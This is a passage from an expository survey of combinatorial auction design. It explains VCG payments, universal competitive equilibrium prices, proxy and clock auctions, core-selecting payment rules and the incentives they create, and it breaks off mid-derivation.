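The auctions of de Vries et al. and of Mishra and Parkes give each bidder its own price for each bundle. All prices start at zero. In each round, every bidder names all the bundles it likes best at its current prices, including "nothing" if that is just as good. If the auctioneer cannot satisfy everyone with an allocation that maximises revenue at those prices, it picks some bidders and raises the prices of their favourite bundles by 1.

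Prices clear an economy when they support an allocation in Nisan and Segal's sense, meaning that every bidder gets one of its favourite bundles at those prices and no other allocation would earn the seller more. Economists call this a competitive equilibrium. The allocation is therefore efficient, because total value is the sum of the bidders' profits and the seller's revenue, and no other allocation could raise any of these at the same prices.

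In the example with A, B and G (values 7, 6 and 8), suppose the prices have reached 4 for A on item 1, 4 for B on item 2, and 8 for G on the pair. A and B want their items, G is indifferent, and the seller cannot collect more than 8. These prices clear the main economy, so the auctioneer knows that A and B should win.

The auctioneer does not yet know what to charge the bidders. A's VCG payment is 8 minus B's value for item 2, and B has revealed only that this value is at least 4, so A's payment could be 4, or 2, or nothing.

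Mishra and Parkes prove that clearing prices contain enough information to compute every bidder's VCG payment if and only if they also clear every marginal economy. They call such prices universal competitive equilibrium prices. In the example, this condition fixes the prices that matter. Without A, the efficient allocation gives G the pair, so B must be content with nothing, which requires a price of at least 6 for item 2. In the main economy, B must be willing to buy item 2, which requires a price of at most 6. B's price must therefore be exactly 6. By the same reasoning, A's must be 7 and G's must be 8.

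Let $R$ be the most revenue the seller could collect at these prices, and $R_{-i}$ the most it could collect without bidder $i$. Let $\pi_j$ be bidder $j$'s best profit at its quoted prices. Because the prices clear both economies, the highest total values with and without bidder $i$ are

$$V = R + \sum_j \pi_j \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{-i} = R_{-i} + \sum_{j \neq i} \pi_j.$$

Bidder $i$'s VCG profit is the difference $V - V_{-i}$, which equals $\pi_i + (R - R_{-i})$. The auctioneer can therefore charge the quoted price $p_i(x_i)$ and give back a discount:

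$$p_i^{\text{VCG}} = p_i(x_i) - (R - R_{-i}).$$

A pays 7 − (13 − 8) = 2 and B pays 6 − (13 − 8) = 1, the same as in the sealed auction. During the auction, bidders answer as if they would pay the quoted prices in full. Mishra and Parkes also describe a version that shows each bidder a running discount, which can rise or fall.

The discount avoids an impossibility result by de Vries and colleagues, which applies to auctions where prices rise along a single path and winners pay the final price. With two items and at least three bidders, if one bidder doesn't treat the items as substitutes, the others can have valuations for which no such auction can end in VCG payments. In the example, A's and B's prices must add up to at least 8 to clear the market, while their VCG payments add up to 3.

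The auction of de Vries and colleagues has no discounts, but it can still produce the VCG payment of one bidder chosen in advance by raising that bidder's prices only when there is no alternative. If A were chosen, the final prices would be 2 for A and 6 for B. A second run with B chosen could produce B's payment of 1, with A's price at 7. Mishra and Parkes object that bidders have no incentive to take part in a run that only sets another bidder's payment.

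A milder form of this problem affects their own auctions. In the simpler of their two designs, the auctioneer picks an economy that has not yet cleared and raises prices for the bidders left unsatisfied in it. If the auctioneer starts with the main economy, prices reach 4, 4 and 8 after twelve rounds, and A and B have won. Five more rounds bring A's price to 7 and B's to 6. But B's payment is 8 minus A's final price, so A's answers in these extra rounds affect only what B pays. If A pretended to be indifferent at 4, it would still win and pay 2, while B would pay 4 instead of 1.

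Every answer is a best reply for A in those rounds, so honest answers are too. Mishra and Parkes suggest clearing the main economy last, so that bidders don't know what they have won while they answer. In *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*, Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) regard decisions that cannot affect a bidder's own outcome as a practical difficulty for iterative versions of VCG in general.

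Universal prices have since become a general tool for designing auctions. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (Lubin, 2025) shows how to turn a linear program that describes ordinary clearing prices into one that describes universal prices, and derives auctions with a single price path from the result.

### The ascending proxy auction

*Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2002) describes an auction in which winners pay their own bids. In the proxy version, each bidder reports a valuation to a proxy, a program that bids on its behalf. All bids stay open, but each bidder can win at most one of its own. In each round, the auctioneer finds the compatible set of bids with the highest total. Each losing proxy then picks the bundle that would earn its bidder the most at one increment above its last bid on that bundle, and bids that amount. The auction ends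 when no losing proxy has a profitable bid left.

Suppose bids in the example rise by 1 at a time and ties go to A and B. All three proxies open at 1. The table shows the bids each time the lead changes, with the final bids in the last row.

| A's bid for item 1 | B's bid for item 2 | G's bid for the pair | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A and B |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | G |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | A and B |
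| 2 | 2 | 5 | G |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | A and B |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | G |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | A and B |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | A and B |

G's proxy will not bid 9 for a pair worth 8, so A and B win and pay 4 each. The allocation is efficient, but the payments are well above the VCG payments of 2 and 1, which gives A a reason to lie. If A tells its proxy that item 1 is worth only 3, the proxy stops at 3 and B's proxy has to go up to 5 to beat G, so A pays 1 less and B pays 1 more. In a 2001 draft of the paper, Ausubel and Milgrom note that when rivals bid straightforwardly, bidding as slowly as possible is always a best reply.

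Truthful reporting is an equilibrium when the final bids do equal the VCG payments. The condition that guarantees this is bidder-submodularity: a bidder must never add more value to a larger group of bidders than to a smaller one. If $V(M)$ is the highest total value that the bidders in group $M$ could get from the items, the condition is

$$V(M \cup \{j\}) - V(M) \;\ge\; V(M' \cup \{j\}) - V(M')$$

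for every bidder $j$ and all groups $M \subseteq M'$ that do not include $j$.

The example fails this test because A adds value alongside G only when B is also present. When only G is present, the items are worth 8, and adding A leaves the total at 8. When B and G are present, the items are also worth 8, but adding A raises the total to 13, a gain of 5.

De Vries and colleagues prove that the same condition makes their auction end in VCG payments. They also consider a weaker condition, that removing a group of bidders from the *full* set lowers total value by at least the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The VCG outcome is in the core exactly when this weaker condition holds, but the condition is not enough for their auction. A few bidders can end up competing with each other in early rounds, and if they complement one another, their prices may rise too far, and the auction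 never lowers prices. With the final discount of Mishra and Parkes, the weaker condition is enough, and the auction can stop as soon as the main economy clears. The example fails this condition too, because removing A and B together lowers total value by 5, while the losses from removing each alone sum to 5 + 5 = 10.

Bidder-submodularity is a condition on how bidders affect each other, and it holds whenever every bidder regards the items as substitutes. In the variant where G would pay 4 for either item and 8 for both, A adds 3 to the total value whether only G is present or B is too, so the proxy auction ends in the VCG payments.

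Submodularity can also hold by chance when some bidder sees complements. It always holds with two bidders, because together they can never get more value from the items than the sum of what each would get alone. Ausubel and Milgrom's draft therefore lists two-bidder auctions among the cases in which straightforward bidding is an equilibrium, along with auctions in which the winner wants everything on sale.

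A seller usually cannot tell in advance whether the bidders' valuations will satisfy the condition. Truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium of the proxy auction only if the condition holds for every set of valuations the bidders might have, which in practice means ruling out complements. A bidder then has to trust that its rivals bid truthfully and view the items as substitutes.

### One price per item: the CC+ auction

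Separate prices for every bidder and bundle are hard to follow, and bidders would much prefer one public price per item. Blumrosen and Nisan show that ascending auctions can be efficient for all valuations only if their prices differ between bidders and are not just sums of item prices. Yet *Efficiency with Linear Prices?* (Bichler, Shabalin and Ziegler, 2013) achieves full efficiency and an ex-post equilibrium for general valuations with item prices alone, by having bidders reveal far more in each round than their favourite bundle.

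The starting point is a simple clock auction without a final bid round. The price of an item rises whenever at least two bidders want it, and at the end the auctioneer picks the best combination from all the bids made. *Efficiency and Pricing in Combinatorial Auctions and the Impact of Side Constraints* (Ziegler, 2012) analyses how this auction can lose efficiency when bidders bid only on their favourite bundle at current prices. Suppose bidder 1 values item 1 at 10. Bidders 2 and 3 each value the pair at 10, and bidder 2 also values item 2 alone at 4. While both prices rise together, bidder 2 always gains more from the pair than from item 2, and by the time the pair is too expensive, so is item 2, so bidder 2 never bids on item 2 alone. Bidder 1 wins item 1, item 2 goes unsold, and the auction achieves a value of 10 out of a possible 14. In larger, similar cases with $m$ items, efficiency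 can fall to about $2/(m+1)$.

In the CC+ auction, a truthful bidder instead bids in every round on *every* bundle worth at least its current price. Bidder 2 would then have bid 4 for item 2, and the auctioneer would have found the better allocation.

That ensures efficiency in this case, but the payments also need attention. Take A, B and G again, with both prices rising by 1 per round. G bids for the pair until the prices are 4 and 4. At 5 and 5 only A and B remain, each wanting a different item, so an ordinary clock auction stops. Applying the VCG formula to the bids of 5, 5 and 8 would charge A and B 3 each, because neither has had to bid as high as its true value.

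A could exploit this by also bidding for item 2, which it doesn't need, at a price of 5. That pushes the price to 6, B raises its bid to 6, and A's payment for item 1 falls to 2. Ziegler gives a similar example to show that a rule that ensures full efficiency may still not make truthful bidding an ex-post equilibrium.

The CC+ auction therefore raises an item's price as long as even one bidder wants it. The clock continues to 7 for item 1 and 6 for item 2, and everyone's highest bids match their true values, up to the size of the price steps. The auctioneer computes VCG payments from these bids.

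The general argument applies almost directly. Honest rivals keep bidding up to their full values whatever A does, so A cannot influence what they reveal. A's own highest bids serve as its VCG report.

The auctioneer may therefore have to collect every bidder's value for every package, including how much the winners would have been willing to pay. With $n$ bidders and $m$ items, that is $n2^m$ values. Ziegler concedes that this is almost a VCG auction, except that bidders watch prices rise, and presents CC+ as a way to find out what a clock auction would need for full efficiency, not as a format for sellers to adopt.

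### What the guarantees cost

Mishra and Parkes prove that their kind of auction needs prices specific to each bidder and bundle even when all items are substitutes. In the worst case the number of prices is exponential in the number of items, although the auctioneer has to quote prices only for bundles that somebody wants.

Winners disclose more in some auctions than in others. In the A, B and G example, the universal prices equal the winners' full values, so A and B disclose those values completely. In an example from Mishra and Parkes, a winner who values its item at 6 faces a final price of 4, and the auctioneer never learns how far above 4 its value is. Raising one bidder's prices at a time is slow, but raising everyone's at once makes bidders reveal more than the auctioneer needs.

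Ziegler's simulations compare the number of rounds and bids in CC+ with those in iBundle, an earlier auction with personalised bundle prices that Mishra and Parkes later extended. All the simulated bidders followed the truthful strategy for their auction.

| Simulated sale | Items | Bidders | iBundle rounds | iBundle bids | CC+ rounds | CC+ bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport routes | 25 | 15 | 77 | 7,785 | 37 | 825 |
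| Land, 9 plots | 9 | 5 | 1,537 | 484,560 | 295 | 80,341 |
| Land, 15 plots | 15 | 6 | over 500 | over 4.8 million | 43 | 369,040 |

A single iBundle auction for the 15 plots took more than 60 hours of computing. These figures understate the computing that personalised prices require, because iBundle stops when the main economy clears, and computing VCG payments when bidders are not substitutes would take further rounds. The transport sale needed little computing for its size because each bidder wanted only about 16 bundles.

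Ziegler considers more than fifty rounds unacceptable in most auctions with human bidders, and notes that people in one laboratory experiment made about 10 to 12 bids per round however many bundles were profitable. When the simulated CC+ bidders could bid on only their ten best bundles per round, average efficiency in the 15-plot sale fell from 99.9% to 91.9%, and to 74% in the worst instance. When bidders leave out profitable bundles like this, the auction no longer finds the efficient allocation even if their bids are honest, and the proof that honesty is an equilibrium no longer applies. Larger price steps would reduce the number of rounds, but also efficiency. Software could do the bidding, as in the proxy auction, but companies would still have to work out the values to give it, and Nisan and Segal's bound rules out any format that always spares them that work.

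Low revenue is another reason for sellers to be unenthusiastic about the auctions of Mishra and Parkes and the CC+ auction, which reproduce the VCG outcome. In the example with A, B and G, the proxy auction collects 8 instead of VCG's 3, but truthful bidding is no longer an equilibrium. Truthful bidding is guaranteed to be an equilibrium of the proxy auction when items are substitutes, but in that case VCG also avoids the revenue problems that concern sellers.

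## How core-selecting payments reward understating one's value

The proxy auction collects 8 from A and B by simulating many rounds of bidding. A seller can also calculate the same total directly from sealed bids. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, discuss one such rule, which European governments have used to sell spectrum. Economists call it the VCG-nearest rule, or the quadratic rule, and Bosshard and colleagues say it is common in practice. Ausubel and Baranov (2010), in *Core-Selecting Auctions with Incomplete Information*, report that the British regulator Ofcom had already run two spectrum auctions with it. They also report that American aviation regulators planned to use it for landing slots at New York's airports until airlines sued.

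### The core payments nearest to VCG

The auctioneer first picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, as in VCG. It then looks for payments that leave no group of bidders able to make the seller a better offer. Let $W$ be the set of winners, $b_i$ winner $i$'s bid for the bundle it wins, and $w(C)$ the highest total reported value that a group of bidders $C$ could get from the items. The payments are in the core if no winner pays more than its bid and, for every group $C$,

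$$\sum_{i \in W \setminus C} p_i \;\ge\; w(C) - \sum_{i \in W \cap C} b_i.$$

The right-hand side is the extra value the members of $C$ would get if they had all the items to themselves, so it is the most they would offer the seller to turn the other winners away. The left-hand side is what those other winners pay.

When A, B and G bid 7, 6 and 8, the group of B and G requires A to pay at least 8 − 6 = 2, and the group of A and G requires B to pay at least 8 − 7 = 1. These minimums are the VCG payments, and they total 3. G alone requires A and B to pay at least 8 between them, which is 5 more.

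Many payments meet all three conditions, including 7 and 6, the full bids. The VCG-nearest rule considers only those with the lowest total, which here is 8, and picks the pair that minimises

$$(p_A - 2)^2 + (p_B - 1)^2.$$

The sum of squares is smallest when A and B split the shortfall equally. A therefore pays 2 + 2.5 = 4.5 and B pays 1 + 2.5 = 3.5, which leaves each with a profit of 2.5.

### Two bidders with one bill

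Suppose A bids 5 instead of 7, while B and G bid truthfully. The local bids total 11, so A and B still win. A's VCG payment is still 2, because it depends only on the other bids, but B's rises from 1 to 3. The shortfall is now 3, so A pays 3.5 and B pays 4.5. A's lower bid has therefore shifted 1 of the total payment from A to B.

For any bid $b$ between 2 and 8, A pays $1 + b/2$, so lowering its bid by one unit reduces its payment by half a unit. A does best by bidding just above 2, which is just enough for A and B together to outbid G and reduces A's payment to about 2.

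B has the same opportunity. If A is honest and B bids 3.5, B pays 2.25 instead of 3.5. If B is honest and A bids 3.5, A pays 2.75 instead of 4.5. But if both bid 3.5, their bids total only 7, and G wins the pair for 7. The allocation is then worth 8 instead of 13, so efficiency falls to 62%, and each local bidder loses the profit of 2.5 it would have made if both had been honest.

This is a free-rider problem. A and B both benefit from beating G, but each would rather the other paid more of the 8. Auction theorists call it the threshold problem because the small bidders must together reach a certain total to win. A also has to guess how low it can safely bid, because if B's value were 2 instead of 6, A would have to bid more than 6 to win.

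G cannot rely on another bidder to help it win. When it wins, it pays the sum of the local bids, regardless of its own bid. Truthful bidding therefore remains a dominant strategy for G, as long as each bidder bids only on the bundle it wants.

### When truthful bidding survives

If the VCG payments already satisfy every core condition, they are also the nearest core payments. In the variant where G would pay 4 for either item and 8 for both, A and B each pay 4 under both rules, and A saves nothing by bidding 5.

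Day and Milgrom (2007), in *Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, prove that truthful bidding is an ex-post equilibrium in such cases under every rule that picks a bidder-optimal core outcome. A core outcome is bidder-optimal if no other core outcome makes some bidders better off without making others worse off. As with the proxy auction, truthful bidding is guaranteed to be an equilibrium if all the bidders regard the items as substitutes.

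Even then, the auction is not strategyproof if bidders may submit any bids. Suppose G values each item at 4 but submits a single bid of 8 for the pair. A then faces the same bids as in the original example and gains by understating its value. Ex-post equilibrium and strategyproofness usually coincide in a sealed auction, but they differ here because no bidder who regards the items as substitutes would truthfully bid as G did.

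Whenever the VCG-nearest rule charges honest bidders something other than their VCG payments, at least one winner could have gained by lying.

### How much a lie can earn

Day and Milgrom found that every core-selecting rule limits that gain. Whatever the other bidders report, no bid can earn a bidder more than its VCG profit. If A made more than its VCG profit of 5, the seller, B and G would share less than 8 of the total value of 13. They could create 8 without A, so the outcome would not be in the core.

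A bidder who knows the other bids can get almost all of its VCG profit by bidding its true value minus that profit on every bundle. For A, this means bidding about 7 − 5 = 2. The most a bidder can gain by lying is therefore its VCG profit minus its profit from bidding truthfully. The table compares three core-selecting rules in the example.

| Payment rule | A pays if all are honest | B pays if all are honest | A's largest gain from lying | B's largest gain from lying |
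|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners pay their bids | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Proxy auction | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| VCG-nearest | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The gains add up to 5 under either rule that collects 8, and their total would rise by 1 for each extra unit of revenue. This is the argument for choosing core payments with the lowest total. Day and Milgrom prove more generally that if a rule always picks a bidder-optimal outcome, no other core-selecting rule can reduce one bidder's largest gain without increasing another's.

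A bidder who doesn't know the other bids is unlikely to risk cutting its bid from 7 to 2, so the reward for a small understatement may matter more. Ausubel and Baranov describe an argument by Aytek Erdil and Paul Klemperer that a class of payment rules, including the proxy auction's, rewards small understatements less. In the example, A pays 4 in the proxy auction whether it bids 7 or 6. Under the VCG-nearest rule, the same cut saves it 0.5.

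Day and Milgrom also show that if all the bidders know each other's values, understatement need not cause inefficiency. A could bid 4.5 and B 3.5, with ties going to them, and neither could bid less without losing to G. But bids of 2 and 6 would also be an equilibrium, as would 7 and 1, so A and B would have to settle on the same equilibrium. Beck (2013), in *Essays on core-selecting auctions*, found that with full information, under both VCG and bidder-optimal core-selecting rules, any allocation can arise in equilibrium, with any payments that leave no bidder worse off than if it had not taken part.

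Core-selecting payments weaken the incentive to bid truthfully, but they give the seller more revenue and some protection against false names. Day and Milgrom prove that, among auctions that choose the allocation with the highest reported value, core-selecting auctions are exactly those in which a bidder can never use several names to earn more than its VCG profit under one name. The company that registered twice and won the pair for nothing under VCG would pay 8 in total under a core-selecting rule. Day and Milgrom also argued that if a rule always picks the core payments with the lowest total, higher bids can never reduce revenue. Lamy (2010) corrected this claim in *Core-selecting package auctions*, showing that it is true with two goods but that no bidder-optimal rule can guarantee it for all preferences with three or more.

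### Why no auction can guarantee a core outcome

A core-selecting rule chooses an outcome that is in the core with respect to the *bids*. When A and B each bid 3.5 and G wins for 7, no group appears able to make a better deal. But given their true values, A and B could pay the seller 4.5 and 3.5 for the items, and A, B and the seller would all be better off.

In *On the impossibility of core-selecting auctions*, Goeree and Lien (2016) proved that if an auction, whatever its rules, has a Bayes–Nash equilibrium that always reaches the core with respect to true values, it must give the seller and every bidder the same profits as VCG. No such auction exists if the VCG outcome is sometimes outside the core.

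The proof begins with the profit a bidder must receive. Let $\pi(v)$ be a local bidder's expected profit in equilibrium when its value is $v$, and $q(v)$ its chance of winning. A bidder with a slightly higher value, $v + \varepsilon$, could bid as if its value were $v$ and would make an extra $\varepsilon$ each time it won. Its equilibrium profit must be at least that high, so $\pi(v+\varepsilon) \ge \pi(v) + \varepsilon\, q(v)$. Applying the same reasoning to a bidder with value $v$ who imitates one with value $v + \varepsilon$ gives an upper limit, and together the two limits imply

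$$\pi(v) = \pi(0) + \int_0^v q(t)\, dt.$$

The chance of winning at each value therefore determines expected profit, apart from the constant $\pi(0)$. Core outcomes are efficient, so every auction that always reaches the core gives the bidder the same chance of winning as VCG does. A bidder with a value of zero makes no profit in either auction, so the bidder's *average* profit must equal its average VCG profit.

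But a core outcome never gives a bidder more than its VCG profit. Since the bidder's profit has the same average as its VCG profit, the two must be equal, except perhaps in cases with zero probability.

Replacing dominant strategies with the much weaker Bayes–Nash standard thus does not help a designer who wants core outcomes. Bidders must keep some profit in return for revealing their values, which limits revenue, often to less than the core requires. If the possible valuations include all those in which a bundle is worth the sum of its items, an auction can guarantee core outcomes only if all bidders always regard the goods as substitutes. Even then, the auction must give bidders their VCG profits. Market-clearing item prices also produce core outcomes, but no auction can guarantee such prices in equilibrium if they would leave bidders with less than their VCG profits.

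The theorem assumes that bidders' values are independent and can be as low as zero. *Weakest Bidder Types and New Core-Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2025) drops the second assumption. It shows that if the auctioneer can rule out some valuations in advance, truthful bidding may be optimal in infinitely many core-selecting auctions, even where the VCG outcome is outside the core. For example, a seller who knew that A's value was at least 6 and B's at least 5 could charge them 6 and 5 regardless of their bids. Neither could lower its payment by lying, and the total of 11 would exceed G's 8.

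### What bidders do when values are private

Goeree and Lien worked out how bidders would behave under the VCG-nearest rule when there are two local bidders and one global bidder. Each local bidder's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the global bidder's between 0 and 2. All values are independent, and each bidder knows only its own. The global bidder bids truthfully, so the problem is to find the local bidders' best bids.

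Suppose local bidder 1 has value $v$ and considers raising its bid from $b$ to $b + \varepsilon$. This turns a loss into a win if the global bid is within $\varepsilon$ above the local bidders' original total, which happens with probability $\varepsilon/2$. Bidder 1 then pays about its own bid and makes a profit of about $v - b$, so the expected benefit is about $\tfrac12\varepsilon(v-b)$.

The higher bid also costs bidder 1 an extra $\varepsilon/2$ in the cases where the local bidders would have won anyway and the global bid exceeds $b$. These are the cases in which bidder 2's VCG payment depends on bidder 1's bid. Their probability is half of bidder 2's average bid, $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[b_2]$, so the expected cost is $\tfrac14\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}[b_2]$. At the best bid, benefit and cost are equal, which gives

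$$v - b = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}[b_2].$$

Each local bidder therefore bids its value minus a fixed amount $\alpha$, or zero if its value is below $\alpha$. When both do this, the average bid is $(1-\alpha)^2/2$, so $\alpha = (1-\alpha)^2/4$, which gives $\alpha = 3 - 2\sqrt2$, or about 0.17. A local bidder with a value of 0.8 bids about 0.63, and one with a value of 0.1 bids zero and hopes the other local bidder will beat the global bidder without its help.

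Goeree and Lien calculate that this equilibrium achieves 98% of VCG's total value and 91% of its revenue, and that its outcomes are on average about 26% further from the true core than VCG's. In this setting, the rule does worse than VCG on both revenue and distance from the core, the two measures it was meant to improve.

Ausubel and Baranov, who derived the same equilibrium independently, find that the items go to the side that values them less in about 16% of auctions. The share of value lost is much smaller because the global bidder can win with the lower value only if that value is within about 0.34 of the local total. The global bidder gains most from the change of rule. Its average profit rises from 0.29 under VCG to 0.47, while each local bidder's falls from 0.21 to 0.13.

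### When the local bidders' values move together

Two local bidders may well have similar values, for instance if they are phone companies planning to use the same technology in different regions. Ausubel and Baranov model this by assuming the two local values are identical with probability $\gamma$ and independent otherwise. The bidders know $\gamma$ but not which case they are in. The table gives average revenue, followed by the share of auctions that end in the efficient allocation. Among the core payments with the lowest total, the nearest-bid rule picks those closest to the winners' bids rather than to their VCG payments.

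| Payment rule | Independent values | $\gamma = 0.5$ | Identical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 0.583, 100% | 0.542, 100% | 0.500, 100% |
| Proxy auction | 0.536, 87% | 0.585, 93% | 0.667, 100% |
| VCG-nearest | 0.533, 84% | 0.520, 84% | 0.519, 83% |
| Nearest-bid | 0.500, 81% | 0.452, 77% | 0.417, 75% |
| Winners pay their bids | 0.547, 88% | 0.541, 90% | 0.541, 90% |

VCG's revenue falls as the local bidders' values become more correlated, because VCG collects least when both values are high, and this then happens more often.

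Correlation between the local bidders' values improves the proxy auction by removing the opportunity to free-ride. The local bidder with the lower bid may have to pay that bid in full while its partner pays the rest, so it has a strong reason to bid less. The higher local bidder's payment doesn't depend on its own bid. With independent values, the equilibrium bid is $1 + \ln v$, or zero if that is negative. A bidder with a value of 0.9 bids 0.89, but one with a value of 0.5 bids only 0.31, and one with a value below 0.37 bids zero. If the two values are always identical, neither bidder can expect the other to bid more, and both bid truthfully. The auction is then fully efficient and earns a third more than VCG. But there is also an equilibrium in which one local bidder bids truthfully and the other bids zero.

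Under the VCG-nearest rule, local bidders with identical values each bid two-thirds of their value. Revenue is then slightly higher than under VCG, but the rule picks the wrong allocation in one auction out of six.

Ausubel and Baranov expect substantial correlation in spectrum auctions, so they conclude, contrary to Goeree and Lien, that policymakers may have good reason to prefer a core-selecting auction to VCG. Their figures support the proxy auction much more strongly than the VCG-nearest rule that regulators adopted. In all three columns, charging winners their bids raises more revenue than VCG-nearest and finds the efficient allocation more often.

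The revenue ranking also depends on how strong the local bidders are. If high local values are more common than low ones, both the proxy auction and VCG-nearest earn more than VCG at every level of correlation. If low values are more common, VCG's revenue advantage under independent values grows. Adding a third item and a third local bidder makes free-riding worse, but adding competitors for the same items makes local bidders bid more aggressively.

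### Bidding too much on the wrong bundle

These equilibria assume that each local bidder can bid only on the item it wants. Beck objects that this restriction rules out overbidding. Perschak (2015) explains in *Overbidding Strategies in Combinatorial Auctions* that a bidder who may bid on every bundle can sometimes reduce its payment by bidding more than its true value.

In the original example, suppose A bids its true value of 7 for item 1 but also bids 11 for the pair, which is worth only 7 to it. The best allocation still gives item 1 to A and item 2 to B, for a total of 13. Without B, however, A's bid of 11 would win the pair, so B's VCG payment rises from 1 to 11 − 7 = 4. A's remains 2. The VCG payments total 6, which is 2 short of the required 8, so each bidder pays 1 more, bringing A's payment to 3 and B's to 5. A has cut its payment from 4.5 to 3 without lowering its bid for item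 1, so the local bidders still outbid G by a wide margin.

A risks winning the pair. If B's value were 3, the separate local bids would total only 10, and A would get both items for 8, a loss of 1. If A had bid honestly, it would have won item 1 for 6, a profit of 1.

Ott and Beck (2013) prove in *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions* that when bidders know each other's values, every such auction has equilibria with overbidding, whatever those values are. These equilibria can raise more revenue than those with understated bids, and can make the winners' prices more unequal. In a simple setting with independent private values, Ott and Beck find that some of these auctions have equilibria in which bidders understate some values and overstate others. In these equilibria, expected efficiency is higher than when the rules prevent overbidding, and expected revenue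 is higher than under VCG. Goeree and Lien's comparison with VCG therefore depends partly on which bids the auctioneer accepts.

In a second setting, Ott and Beck show that at least one bidder overbids in every equilibrium that uses only undominated strategies. A strategy is undominated if no other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. No bidder understates its value for the bundle it wins, so the threshold problem does not arise, and the outcome is efficient and in the true core. By Goeree and Lien's theorem, such an outcome is possible only if the VCG outcome would also be in the core or if the setting violates one of the theorem's assumptions.

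## The combinatorial clock auction: why its truthful equilibrium is fragile

A combinatorial clock auction (CCA) begins with a clock phase, in which item prices rise until demand no longer exceeds supply. Bidders then submit a single round of sealed final bids, after which the auction applies its payment rule. With VCG payments, truthful bidding in both stages is an ex-post equilibrium. But that equilibrium depends on each bidder submitting honest final bids, even though those bids often cannot affect its own bundle or payment. Rivals who doubt that a bidder's final bids will be honest have a reason to misstate their own demand in the clock phase.

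### From the clock-proxy auction to the regulators' CCA

Lawrence Ausubel, Peter Cramton and Paul Milgrom presented the design at an FCC conference in 2003 and published it in 2006 as the clock-proxy auction, which runs a clock phase before the ascending proxy auction. It addressed two weaknesses of the simultaneous multiple-round auction, which regulators had used since 1994. Because that auction takes bids only on single licences, a bidder who wanted New York and Washington together could be left with one of them, at a price above its value alone. Winners also paid their own bids, which encouraged demand reduction. Package bids remove the first problem, and payments close to VCG reduce the second. The clock phase was meant to spare bidders from valuing every bundle, because rising prices show them which bundles are within reach.

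Ausubel and Baranov (2014) describe in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction* how regulators adopted and changed the proposal. Trinidad and Tobago used it first, in 2005, and Britain followed with two small sales in 2008. Eight more countries, including Australia, Canada and Switzerland, used it to sell the frequencies that television had given up. Regulators kept the sealed final bids but replaced the proxy auction's payments with VCG-nearest ones, sometimes weighted by how much each bidder won. Most also added a third stage, in which bidders who have already won a quantity of interchangeable spectrum bid for particular frequencies.

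The way these auctions applied reserve prices affected the incentive to bid truthfully. Early British auctions used reserve prices only to set a minimum for each winner's total payment. If that minimum was higher than what a bidder would otherwise have paid, the bidder could sometimes gain by bidding above its value for extra items, because the difference covered their cost. Later auctions in Australia, Canada and Britain instead treated each item's reserve price as a bid from a fictitious rival.

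### How early bids limit later ones

In each clock round, the auctioneer announces a price for every type of licence and each bidder says how many of each it wants. Prices rise wherever demand exceeds supply. Clock bids are binding, so a bidder who asks for bundle $x$ at prices $p$ has offered to pay the bundle's total price, $p \cdot x$. In the final round, bidders can raise their clock bids and add bids on other bundles. The auctioneer then picks the best combination of bids from both phases, accepting at most one from each bidder.

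Without further rules, a bidder could wait until the final round to bid, as people do on eBay, and learn from the others' clock bids without revealing anything. Activity rules prevent this. The simplest kind assigns each licence a number of points, say 100 for New York and 25 for Washington, and forbids a bidder to increase the total points of the licences it bids on from one round to the next.

A bidder can easily abuse points by asking for licences it doesn't want just to keep its total up. Points can also prevent honest bidding. Suppose a bidder would be happy with either city and starts with Washington because it is the better bargain. If Washington's price rises sharply, the bidder would like to switch to New York but has only 25 points, too few to do so.

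A better test compares a bidder's choices in two rounds. If an honest bidder asks for $x_s$ at prices $p_s$ and later for $x_t$ at prices $p_t$, each bundle must have been the more profitable one at the time:

$$v(x_s) - p_s \cdot x_s \ge v(x_t) - p_s \cdot x_t, \qquad v(x_t) - p_t \cdot x_t \ge v(x_s) - p_t \cdot x_s.$$

Adding the two inequalities makes the unknown values cancel:

$$(p_t - p_s) \cdot x_t \;\le\; (p_t - p_s) \cdot x_s.$$

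The cost of the new bundle must therefore have risen by no more than the cost of the old one. Economists call this a revealed-preference condition because it uses only what the bidder's choices reveal.

The same reasoning limits the final bids. If a bidder chose $x_s$ at prices $p_s$, its final bid on any other bundle $x$ must satisfy

$$\hat v(x) \;\le\; \hat v(x_s) + p_s \cdot (x - x_s).$$

For example, a bidder who asked for one licence at a price of 5 per licence, when it could have asked for two, may bid at most 5 more for two licences than for one.

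The 2006 proposal already included a revealed-preference rule, but most early auctions relied on points. Ausubel and Cramton (2011) proposed combining the two in *Activity Rules for the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, and Canada used a combination in 2014. *(Un)expected Bidder Behavior in Spectrum Auctions* (Kroemer, Bichler and Goetzendorff, 2015) describes the Canadian rules. In the clock phase, a bidder could always bid within its points, and could exceed them if its bundle passed the revealed-preference test against every earlier round in which it had given up points. In the final round, it could bid any amount for the bundle it had asked for when the clock stopped. Its bids on all other bundles had to stay within the limit set by the last clock round. Bids on bundles too large for its remaining points also had to stay within the limits from the rounds in which it had given up the points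 it now lacked.

These limits can prevent a bidder from stating its true values only if it has not bid straightforwardly throughout the clock phase. Suppose a bidder values one licence at 10 and two at 16. At a price of 5 each, it would make a profit of 6 on two and 5 on one. If it drops to one licence at that price, and later bids its true value of 10 for one, it may bid no more than 15 for two, which is less than its true value of 16.

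### A final round that cannot change who wins

Suppose the clock phase stops at prices $p^*$ with bidder $i$ asking for $x_i^*$, and these requests use up the supply exactly. Every bidder's final bids must respect the limit from the last clock round. For any other feasible allocation $x$, adding up those limits gives

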